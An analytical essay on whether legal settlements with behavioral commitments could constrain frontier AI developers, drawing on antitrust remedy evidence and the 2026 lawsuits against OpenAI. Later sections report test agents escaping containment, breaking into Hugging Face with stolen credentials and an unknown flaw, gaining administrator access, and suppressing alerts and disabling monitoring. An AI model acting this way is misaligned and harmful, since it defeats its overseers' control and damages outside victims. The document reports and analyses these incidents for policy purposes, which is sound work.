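# Whether behavioral commitments in legal settlements would constrain frontier AI developers

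## What a behavioral settlement is and what it asks of a company

A behavioral settlement ends a government's case against a company in return for the company's promise to act differently. The company may promise to do something, such as supply a competitor, or to stop doing something, such as sharing customers' data. Lawyers call either promise a behavioral or conduct remedy. Antitrust authorities have the longest experience with these remedies. The US Department of Justice obtained its first settlement in the form of a court judgment in 1906, according to the OECD background paper *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022). Privacy regulators, state attorneys general and criminal prosecutors make similar deals.

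Governments have begun to seek such promises from frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI made the first large set in October 2025, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The legal forms and most of the evidence on whether they work come from other fields.

### Why both sides settle

A company under antitrust investigation in the EU has clear reasons to settle by promising to change its behavior. It avoids a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, closes the case without finding that the company did anything illegal. This makes later lawsuits harder to win because national courts must accept a formal finding of infringement but need only consider a settlement as one fact among others, according to the European Union's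 *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016). The OECD adds that if the company does the same thing again, the Commission cannot treat it as a repeat offender when setting the fine.

In exchange, the company accepts duties that last for years, usually pays for any outside supervision, and can be punished for breaking the promise itself. The Commission can fine a company for a broken commitment without proving any breach of competition law.

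A settlement gives the authority a result without having to win the case. When the US Department of Justice settled with RealPage, a rent-pricing software company, it wrote in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that the deal avoided the "time, expense, and uncertainty" of a trial. Speed is a weaker reason to settle than it seems, because two studies cited by the OECD found that settled EU cases took 15% longer on average than cases ending in a finding of infringement.

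An authority that settles gives up the fine, the finding that the company broke the law, and the precedent. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2015 that it was "very important not to make a habit out of settlement". The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Has the Commission Kicked Its Addiction to Commitments Decisions* (2016) links this remark to her view that only courts can develop the case law. Settling also weakens deterrence. In an economic model that the OECD summarizes, deterrence disappears if the authority settles every case it detects. The economist Mario Mariniello, one of the OECD's sources, points out that authorities have the most reason to settle novel cases, because courts are most likely to overturn them, yet a ruling would be most informative in those cases. Nearly any case about AI safety would be novel.

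### Behavioral and structural remedies

A structural remedy is a one-time change to what a company owns or how it is organized. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) accepted one in order to buy a rival maker of wireless networks, Juniper, for $14 billion. Under the settlement that a federal judge approved in August 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), HPE must sell its "Instant On" networking business. (It must also license some of Juniper's software, so the settlement is not purely structural.)

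RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department is behavioral. The decree, proposed in November 2025, lets the company keep its products and customers but requires it to build and run its software differently. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the department alleged that the company fed competing landlords' private data into a common pricing model, helping them align their rents. Under the decree, RealPage may train its models on private lease data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it generates a price. RealPage must also let the department inspect its code and, on request, hand over documents describing how it trains the software. These terms govern how a company trains and operates its models, so they are unusually close to what a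 settlement with a frontier AI developer would contain.

In merger cases, authorities tend to trust structural remedies more than behavioral ones, because a sale happens once and removes the company's ability to repeat the harm. A behavioral remedy leaves both the ability and the motive in place, and as the OECD observes, it often forces a company to act against its own interest, which gives the company a reason to look for a way around it. Structural remedies are less useful for AI safety, though, because a dangerous model stays dangerous under a new owner. Reorganizing a developer could change who decides on a release, but only a behavioral term can govern the routine work of testing, securing and monitoring a model.

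The OECD also separates external behavioral remedies, which govern how a company deals with competitors and customers, from internal ones, which govern its own management. Breaches of external remedies are easier to detect because a competitor that loses access to a supplier will notice and complain, and the Commission often starts its monitoring from such complaints. Most AI safety practices are internal, so outsiders would rarely notice a breach.

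### The legal instruments

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as the court's own judgment. In federal antitrust cases, the Justice Department publishes the proposed decree and takes public comments for at least 60 days. The judge then decides whether entering it is in the public interest. The proposed decree for RealPage drew eight comments. The American Antitrust Institute, which advocates stronger enforcement, asked in its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the individual terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules. The department still supported the decree in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in the Federal Register.

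Judges have little room to side with such critics, since the test is only whether a settlement falls "within the reaches of the public interest". In the HPE case, for example, twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened and established that antitrust staff had rejected HPE's terms as too weak, and that HPE then went to more senior officials, who soon agreed to a deal. The judge thanked the states for bringing this to light but still approved the settlement, partly because the government might have lost at trial or dropped the case.

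Since a change of practice in 1979, antitrust decrees have usually expired after 10 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces Initiative to Terminate Legacy Antitrust Judgments*. RealPage's decree would last seven years, and the department could end it after four. A company that breaks a decree can be punished for contempt of court. In 2018 the department began writing a lower standard of proof into its settlements, which made contempt easier to prove, according to the law firm Jones Day's *DOJ Toughens Antitrust Consent Decree Enforcement* (2018). Under RealPage's terms, the government would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not. It could then ask the judge to extend the decree, and RealPage would have to pay the costs of successful enforcement.

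An agency issues a consent order without a judge's approval. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices as well as competition, uses consent orders for most of its privacy cases. The company signs without admitting liability and waives judicial review. The commissioners then normally take public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). Privacy orders have commonly run for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation and issue injunctions. This is often the first time the company's money is at stake, since the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in the IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), found that in most privacy cases the company paid nothing for the original violation.

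State attorneys general can use less formal agreements. Many state consumer laws let them accept a written assurance instead of suing. Some states involve a court, while others require only the attorney general's signature. The assurance sets how long the company's duties last. Unless a court has adopted the assurance, a breach is not contempt, and the attorney general has to sue. New York law makes that suit easier by treating the breach as proof of the underlying violation unless the company rebuts it. A memorandum of understanding, the form California used with OpenAI, has no standard procedure. The consequences of a breach depend on its terms and on the attorney general's existing powers over the company.

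In the EU, the equivalent is a commitment decision. The Commission sets out its concerns, the company offers commitments, and competitors and customers get at least a month to comment before the Commission makes the commitments binding. Most of these decisions last five years, though some last seven or ten. If the company breaches them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover, charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies, or reopen the case. By late 2022, the Commission had punished only one breach. Microsoft had promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, but one version of Windows lacked the choice screen between May 2011 and July 2012, according to Lexgo's *The Commission fines Microsoft 561 million for breaching commitments*. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million.

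The EU has carried this instrument over into its AI Act for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if the developer of such a model offers safety commitments during formal talks, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. The penalty for breaking those commitments is less clear than in antitrust. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested". A promise that the developer volunteered may not count as a requested measure, and the article mentions commitments only as a factor in setting the size of a fine. The Commission could presumably take the extra step of formally requesting the same measure, then fine the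 developer for refusing.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, US prosecutors file a criminal charge and then hold it back, typically for about three years, while the company meets set conditions such as a compliance program. A federal judge has to agree to the delay, but appeals courts have left judges almost no power to reject the terms. British judges have more power because they must find the terms fair, reasonable and proportionate. If US prosecutors conclude that the company broke the agreement, they can go ahead with the charge, usually relying on facts the company has already admitted. Prosecutors can use these agreements only when there is a crime to charge, and a careless safety test would seldom be one.

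### What a settlement would have to change at an AI developer

The leading developers each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. If a model can, for example, give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. But the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy.

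In a capability test, testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its performance with the threshold. The same model scores higher when testers give it better tools or more attempts, so two companies can both truthfully report that they tested for hacking ability even if one learned much more than the other. Someone then has to decide whether to release, delay or restrict the model, and a settlement might change who makes that decision or what evidence they must see first.

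Containment means running a model under test in an isolated computing environment, so that its actions cannot reach real systems. One wrong network setting can break that isolation. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model to write code or run experiments, often before the public has access. Monitoring it means recording what the model does, reviewing the records and limiting which systems the model can access. Security mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and someone outside the company to receive the report.

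EU law already covers part of this. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate those risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a European Commission explainer republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Commission interprets the risk-management duties as covering a model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. These duties are broad, whereas a settlement could specify which test to run, how often, and who may halt a release. RealPage's decree is that specific (data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases) because the Justice Department had a specific theory of which data caused the harm. There is much less agreement on which test result should stop the release of a frontier model.

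### Constraint and success

A company can keep every promise in a settlement even if the settlement made no difference. A commitment constrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without the commitment. It succeeds if the harm it was meant to reduce also falls.

A promise to obey the law is the clearest example of a commitment that doesn't constrain a company. The Commission's policy is to refuse such offers because the law applies anyway. A developer's promise to run the tests already in its safety framework comes close to this, but it would constrain the developer later if commercial pressure would otherwise have led it to drop those tests after two years. The comparison with what the developer would have done without the settlement therefore has to cover the settlement's whole term. Cosmetic compliance, where a company meets the wording without changing the conduct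 at issue, also fails the standard.

A remedy can also constrain a company without achieving its purpose. After the European Commission fined Google in 2018 over its Android phone software and ordered it to change its conduct, Google began showing European users a screen on which to choose their search engine. Yet its share of the European search market only fell from 93.88% in January 2020 to 93.11% a year later, according to figures the OECD reports. Elzinga and Crandall (2002) would give more weight to the market share than to the new screen, since they argue in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* that any antitrust remedy should ultimately be judged by its effect on consumer welfare.

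Both standards require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and authorities seldom make one. The OECD calls such evaluations "sporadic" in abuse-of-dominance cases, partly because the evaluator must estimate what the market would have looked like without the abuse. Success is even harder to judge in AI safety because the worst harms may be rare or may never have happened, so five years without one would be weak evidence that a commitment had worked. Constraint leaves more evidence, such as a release that the company postponed or a test it had not run before.

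## How often behavioral remedies have worked

Few studies have reviewed many antitrust remedies at once. The most useful one covers EU cases, where behavioral remedies are the norm. It found that companies usually did what the European Commission required, but that fewer than half of the remedies fully achieved their purpose. Two American studies of mergers allow a comparison with structural remedies, but the one that directly compares behavioral and structural remedies is based on at most ten cases.

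### The European Commission's 2025 evaluation

The Commission hired a consortium led by the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA to review its remedies, and published the report, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, in February 2025. The evaluators first collected all 108 non-cartel antitrust decisions the Commission took from January 2003 to December 2022. Of these, 57 were prohibition decisions, in which the Commission finds that a company broke the law, and 51 were commitment decisions.

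Most prohibition decisions only ordered the company to stop the infringement, and 12 added a further remedy, according to *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025). All 51 commitment decisions included one, which brings the Commission's total of decisions with remedies to 63. Of the commitment decisions, 38 were purely behavioral, seven mixed behavioral terms with structural elements (such as an airline giving up airport slots), and six were structural.

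The evaluators then chose 12 cases to study in depth. They excluded decisions that courts had annulled or were still reviewing, including the Commission's cases against Google over shopping search and Android. They selected what they considered the five most important of the seven remaining prohibition decisions with remedies. They picked seven of the 49 remaining commitment decisions by ranking them on signs of importance, such as length and number of downloads, while keeping a spread of dates, concerns and remedy types. The sample therefore favors prominent cases and is not random.

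The evaluators gave each remedy two scores. The implementation score measures whether the company did what the decision required, and the effectiveness score measures whether the remedy achieved the Commission's objective. The evaluators relied on documents, interviews and questionnaires, and heard from Commission officials, the companies, and their customers and competitors. They did not estimate market effects statistically because that would have limited them to far fewer cases, according to a presentation by a co-author (Arenas (2025), in *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*).

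The effectiveness score depends partly on how much the Commission was trying to achieve. If it only wanted a company to end a practice, the remedy got full marks on both scores when the company did so, as some of the evaluators acknowledge in Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*. If the Commission also wanted competition to recover, full compliance might not be enough for full marks on effectiveness.

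One of the 12 cases involved two separate remedies, so there are 13 sets of scores. Arenas lists them case by case, and they add up as follows:

| Type of remedy | Number | Fully implemented | Fully effective | Partly effective | Not effective | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely behavioral | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behavioral with structural elements | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
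| Structural | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 13 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Excluding the one inconclusive remedy, companies fully implemented nine of 12 remedies, and five of the 12 were fully effective. Three of the eight purely behavioral remedies, or 38%, succeeded.

Eight remedies are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Counting partial successes raises the result to six out of eight, with an interval of 35% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the evaluators selected prominent cases and two of the eight remedies come from the same case.

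The evaluators concluded that purely behavioral remedies were less effective than the other types, but their scores barely support this. Two of the four remedies with some structural element were fully effective, compared with three of the eight without one. If the type of remedy made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time. Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*, a commentary on the report, goes further and describes structural remedies as generally effective, but there were only two, and one was only partly effective. Both outright failures were behavioral, which is stronger evidence against behavioral remedies.

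The date of a decision predicts its score much better than the type of remedy does. None of the seven remedies from 2004 to 2012 was fully effective, while all five that received a verdict from 2013 onward were. The evaluators think the Commission got better at designing remedies. That may be right, but the three purely behavioral successes also asked for simple things. Motorola had to remove clauses from its patent contracts, the brewer AB InBev had to put labels in more than one language on its products, and the drug company Aspen had to cap its prices. (Aspen's obligations were still running when the evaluators scored them, so that verdict could change.)

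Commitment decisions are the closest match to a negotiated settlement with an AI developer. Companies fully implemented five of the six commitments that received a verdict and four of the six remedies that the Commission imposed. None of the six commitments failed outright, but only two were fully effective, compared with three of the imposed remedies. With so few cases, these differences could easily be noise, though they are also what one would expect if companies offer promises they will find easy to keep.

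### Why companies complied and remedies still fell short

Some remedies were badly matched to their purpose. Microsoft fully complied with an order to offer Windows without its media player, but the evaluators scored the remedy as ineffective. The Commission had assumed that computer makers and buyers would want this version, but few did.

Others came too late. The Commission suspected the chip designer Rambus of hiding its patents from an industry body that was setting a technical standard, then charging high royalties once manufacturers depended on that standard. Rambus agreed to cap its rates and kept its word. But the market had already adapted to the higher rates, and prices fell by less than the Commission expected. The average prohibition case took about 45 months and the average commitment case about 26. (Those averages make settling look faster, whereas the older studies that the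 OECD cited found settled cases slower. The two sets of figures probably cover different cases.)

In one case the evaluators could not tell what the remedy had achieved. The chipmaker Broadcom had promised to drop exclusivity terms from its contracts. Nobody had appointed a monitor, and the main companies in the market declined to say whether the promise had made a difference.

Outright non-compliance was less common. The evaluators found that Mastercard had not implemented the limits on the fees that banks charge each other for card payments, and they scored that remedy as a failure. The case still helped bring about a 2015 EU regulation that limited such fees for the whole industry.

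Differences in oversight complicate comparisons between structural and behavioral remedies. In its commitment cases, the Commission used an outside monitor for every structural remedy but for only about half of the purely behavioral ones. Behavioral remedies may therefore look weaker partly because they were poorly supervised, which a negotiator can fix.

### Evidence from mergers

Authorities that review mergers have relied more on structural remedies, so their record gives a rough idea of how well those remedies work. A 2005 internal study of EU merger remedies found that 57% were effective, 24% were partly effective and 7% were ineffective, according to a summary titled *Merger control*. The 57% is higher than the five out of 12 in the antitrust evaluation, but the two studies used different methods and covered different kinds of cases.

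The FTC's staff reached a more favorable result for US mergers. They reviewed 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and examined 50 of them through case studies, which included interviews with companies in the affected markets. They judged that the remedy had maintained or restored competition in more than 80% of those 50. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, while sales of selected assets succeeded only about 70% of the time. When the FTC (2017) released the study, its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, said the remedies worked "in the vast majority of cases". Her successor, Joseph Simons, considered a 30% failure rate for some divestitures unacceptable. The FTC was evaluating its own orders. Because those orders mostly required divestitures, the study is mainly a benchmark for structural remedies.

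John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, compared the two types in his 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. He gathered published studies that estimated how prices changed after mergers and similar deals, 49 in all, and averaged the results by what the authorities had done. Prices rose by an average of 7.05% after mergers that the authorities cleared with divestitures, and by 16.03% after those cleared with conduct terms. A fully effective remedy should have prevented any increase due to the merger. Kwoka concluded that neither type had worked well and that conduct remedies were "by far the weaker of the two".

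Vita and Osinski, two FTC economists, criticized this analysis in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Only ten of the cases involved remedies, six with divestitures and four with conduct terms. Some cases dated from the 1970s, and agencies other than the FTC and the Justice Department had handled several of the airline and rail mergers. Kwoka also weighted all estimates equally, regardless of precision, and reported no standard errors, so readers could not tell whether the difference between 7% and 16% was just due to chance.

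Kwoka (2017) replied in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* that the older cases were legitimate evidence. He argued that weighting estimates by their precision, though standard in medicine, was not feasible for economic studies of this kind. He accepted that some of his findings rested on few observations and did not permit standard statistical tests. He also conceded that three of the ten cases did not belong in the sample, because the underlying studies had not measured the effect of the remedy. Removing one of them lowered the average increase after divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%, but he pointed out that this was still well above zero.

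Vita (2018), in *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, replied that Kwoka's preferred textbook recommends the weighting Kwoka had called infeasible. Vita added that a sample too small for statistical testing is also too small for sweeping conclusions. He is clearly right about this, even though he was defending his own employer's record. With seven valid cases left across both types, the 16% figure can't support a claim about conduct remedies in general. But the critique offers no evidence that conduct remedies work. Simons, then chairman of the FTC, mentioned Kwoka's book in a speech about the limits of such research and noted that some questions lack data, a large enough sample or a suitable control group (Simons (2020)).

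### The selection problem

Better statistics would not fully solve this, because authorities don't assign remedies at random. In the US, they have often used behavioral terms for mergers between a supplier and its customer (vertical mergers), where the companies usually have no overlapping business to sell. An authority with a weak case may also accept promises because it doubts it could win anything stronger in court. If behavioral terms go to the harder cases, they will have a worse record even when they are as good as any available alternative. For example, Kwoka's 16% could reflect mergers that would have raised prices by 25% without a remedy.

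EU law may create the opposite bias. In a prohibition decision, the Commission can impose a structural remedy only if no behavioral remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. The Commission would then probably use structural remedies in the cases where behavioral ones looked least likely to work, which would make structural remedies seem less effective than they are.

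Publicity distorts the picture too. Journalists and litigators have no reason to write about a company that keeps its promises. The Justice Department later said that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the decree governing its 2010 merger with Ticketmaster, and the case became a standard example of failure. Researchers who start from well-known cases will find more failures like it. The EU evaluators' measures of importance, such as downloads, have a similar weakness. But some failures also go unnoticed, as when a company complies on paper and nobody checks the result, so it is hard to know whether the overall bias is toward failures or successes.

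The Commission accepted 38 purely behavioral sets of commitments in those two decades, but the evaluators reached a verdict on only three, finding one fully effective and two partly effective. Without assumptions about the 35 unexamined sets, the share of the 38 that were fully effective could be anywhere from 3% to 95%.

Some common behavioral terms, such as firewalls, have hardly any evidence behind them. A firewall bars one part of a company from sharing sensitive information with another. The FTC relied on one in 2019 when it let the retailer Staples take control of Essendant, a distributor that also supplied Staples's competitors and held data about their customers. *Conduct Remedies, with 2020 Hindsight* (Kwoka, 2020) reports little direct evidence on whether firewalls work, and research on similar barriers inside financial firms suggests that they leak badly.

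### The case for behavioral remedies

Defenders of behavioral remedies can point out that the alternatives also have problems. Breaking up a company that has always operated as one unit can destroy efficiencies, a risk the Department of Justice considered greater in monopoly cases than in mergers. In remarks the Department published as *Remedy issues section 2 cases*, a witness at government hearings on monopoly law said that courts may see structural relief as too drastic. The witness also warned that orders about conduct can end up banning practices that are already obsolete, or can require a judge's constant supervision.

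Not all critics of behavioral remedies prefer divestiture. Kwoka recounts in *Revisiting Structural Remedies* that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought complex settlements of both kinds had serious deficiencies and that the government should usually go to court to block a harmful merger. On that view, the main problem with a conduct remedy is that it allows a merger the authority could have stopped.

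The value of a behavioral remedy therefore depends on what the authority could realistically get instead. If it could block the merger, a promise that works 38% of the time is a poor substitute. If it would otherwise get nothing, partial success is worth having, and six of the eight EU remedies achieved at least that. The law can also settle the choice in advance, as the EU's antitrust rules do by favoring behavioral remedies. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Merger remedies* (2020) calls this odd, because the Commission prefers divestiture in mergers, where harm is only predicted, but promises in antitrust cases, where it already has evidence that a company broke the law.

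### What carries over to AI safety

A settlement with an AI developer also risks being implemented without being effective. The developer could run every test the settlement lists and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong capability. Antitrust authorities often chose terms that didn't achieve their aims, despite decades of experience with the markets they were trying to fix. Authorities have much less experience with frontier AI.

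Delay is probably a bigger problem for AI. Rambus's customers had adapted to its prices by the time the Commission acted, and EU commitment cases take more than two years on average. A developer can replace its leading model several times in that period, so terms written for one model's abilities or one method of testing may be out of date before they take effect.

The purely behavioral remedies that fully succeeded also required specific acts that people outside the company could see, such as deleting a clause or adding a new label. Some safety commitments require acts of this kind, such as publishing test results before a release. A promise to supervise internal deployment carefully is closer to the Broadcom case, in which outsiders could not or would not report whether anything had changed.

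The incentives to resist antitrust remedies apply only partly to AI safety commitments. Like most conduct remedies, careful testing goes against a company's short-term interest, because it takes time and money and may let a competitor release first. But a developer also has reasons to avoid a serious accident, which could harm its customers and its reputation, whereas a dominant company gains from excluding a competitor. Safety terms may therefore meet less resistance than antitrust terms, at least where the developer would bear much of the damage. The developer is less likely to bear much of it in the largest accidents, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

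Comparing behavioral remedies with structural ones matters less here, since a sale would not make a dangerous model safer. For many safety problems, the realistic alternatives to a behavioral promise are a ban on releasing the model or no change at all, and none of these studies compares promises with either.

AI safety commitments differ from antitrust remedies most in the kind of harm they address. Antitrust remedies aim at prices and market access, which researchers can observe and sometimes measure. Kwoka could at least attempt his comparison because prices exist before and after every merger. Business at OECD, which speaks for companies, has warned that even in antitrust, effects other than price give reviewers more room to reach the result they want. AI safety commitments aim to reduce the chance of accidents that may be rare and, in the worst cases, irreversible. An authority can reopen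 a case if prices stay high, but after a catastrophic accident it may be too late to correct the remedy.

A few years without an accident would be very weak evidence that a settlement had reduced a developer's risk. Suppose a settlement cuts the developer's chance of causing a serious accident from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of going five years without one would rise only from about 90% to about 95%.

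## What would bring an AI developer to settle

A developer settles when the terms would cost it less than fighting. Suppose its lawyers see a 40% chance that a court will order changes costing the company $1 billion, and expect a trial to cost another $300 million in fees, management time and bad publicity. Fighting would then cost $700 million on average, so the developer gains from any cheaper settlement. The authority makes a similar calculation. If it also sees a 40% chance of winning, it should accept terms that achieve 40% of what the court order would, or somewhat less once it counts its own costs and the years of waiting.

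Because a trial is costly for the company, an authority can sometimes negotiate terms that no court would order. But both sides also know that delay weakens the authority's position, especially in AI, where an order may be out of date by the time a court issues it.

By early December 2026, several authorities had open cases about the safety of OpenAI's products or testing, but none had announced a settlement. OpenAI did settle a hiring case with the US Justice Department that August, agreeing to pay $3.2 million over allegations that it had favored workers with temporary visas over US workers, according to Law360's *OpenAI To Pay $3.2M In DOJ Visa Worker Bias Settlement*.

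### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents in a computing environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

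California has since alleged that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records, and that they gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. It also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These events strengthened the authorities' position. Before July, a case about careless testing would have rested mostly on predictions. Now there is a victim and a record of what happened, and OpenAI has admitted the main facts. Anthropic has also reported that its agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

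### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, a year after his office negotiated safety concessions from the company as part of its restructuring. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The suit also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares.

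Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct at issue. Since the complaint is about containment and monitoring, a settlement could plausibly cover how OpenAI isolates its test environments, who monitors the agents, and how soon the company must report an escape. Most of the other American cases concern these subjects only indirectly.

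OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Judging by this reply, OpenAI will probably argue that it met the industry's usual standard because every leading developer has lost control of agents, and California can answer that the whole industry may be careless.

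The deception claim is probably easier to prove, because OpenAI made its assurances in public, but it is less useful for changing how OpenAI tests its models. The natural remedy for a misleading statement is to stop making it, which a developer could do by promising less. California would need the unfairness or nuisance claim to justify detailed duties about testing.

Courts have often limited public nuisance claims against companies. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it, and that liability could otherwise last indefinitely. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that a state product liability law barred similar claims against pharmacies.

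California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, but limited their liability to houses built before 1951. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion. They settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the case began.

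The OpenAI case avoids one problem that defeated the opioid claims. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face itself and had not sold them, so the case is more like one against a factory that leaks chemicals than one against a manufacturer whose customers misuse a product. But California still has to show harm to the public, and the best-documented victim is a single company. Much of the claim depends on what future escapes could do to infrastructure and institutions, and a judge may find that too speculative to justify years of supervision.

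California also lacks information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. California will struggle to say what should change if it doesn't know how the agents escaped. The lawsuit helps because a court can force OpenAI to produce internal documents and make its staff testify. OpenAI may prefer to settle before that happens.

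Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and on research the company published a month later. If a developer's own reports are used as evidence against it, other developers have a reason to publish less.

A trial could easily be three years away. California and other states sued Meta in 2023 and reached trial in August 2026, and the same pace would bring the OpenAI case to trial in the second half of 2029. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction much sooner. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's supreme court made these injunctions somewhat easier for public authorities to obtain. Courts presume public harm when the government is likely to prove that someone is breaking a law that provides for injunctions. An early order to improve containment would strengthen California's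 position more than a large claim for penalties in 2029.

### The cases about ChatGPT

Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They say the chatbot has encouraged violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each state filed in its own courts.

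Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. It is asking for damages, surrendered profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. Suing an executive adds pressure to settle because his own money and reputation are at risk.

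Forty-two state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI in an inquiry they opened in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

The likely conduct terms from these cases are age checks, parental controls, limits on data collection, and rules for how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. These terms would do little about dangerous capabilities or internal deployment. Iowa is the exception because it brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A developer might offer generous child-safety terms in exchange for the states dropping their other claims, so a negotiator who cares about testing should check which claims the settlement would release.

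OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects much of what a chatbot writes, but courts have not resolved the question. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The states also have to prove that ChatGPT caused particular injuries, which is difficult when a user was already ill or in distress.

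The number of cases partly makes up for these weaknesses. OpenAI now faces similar claims in nine state courts, not counting California's suit, and a win in one would not bind the others. Settling with a single state would also leave most of the risk in place, and could encourage more states to sue. OpenAI would pay much more for a deal that includes nearly all the states, as Meta did. OpenAI has also asked for rules covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

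### The FTC and the nonprofits' suit

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It can compel the companies to hand over documents even without a lawsuit. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of the rogue agents.

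An FTC order would apply nationwide and could bind several developers at once, which would answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But the agency's penalties usually start only after a company breaches an order, so the initial threat is weak. To call a practice unfair, the agency must also show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. A chatbot that harms a child meets this standard more easily than an agent that breaks into another company during a test.

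Politics may limit what the FTC asks for. The FTC confirmed the investigation one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. If the administration prefers self-regulation, the FTC might accept a consent order that mostly repeats the companies' existing pledges.

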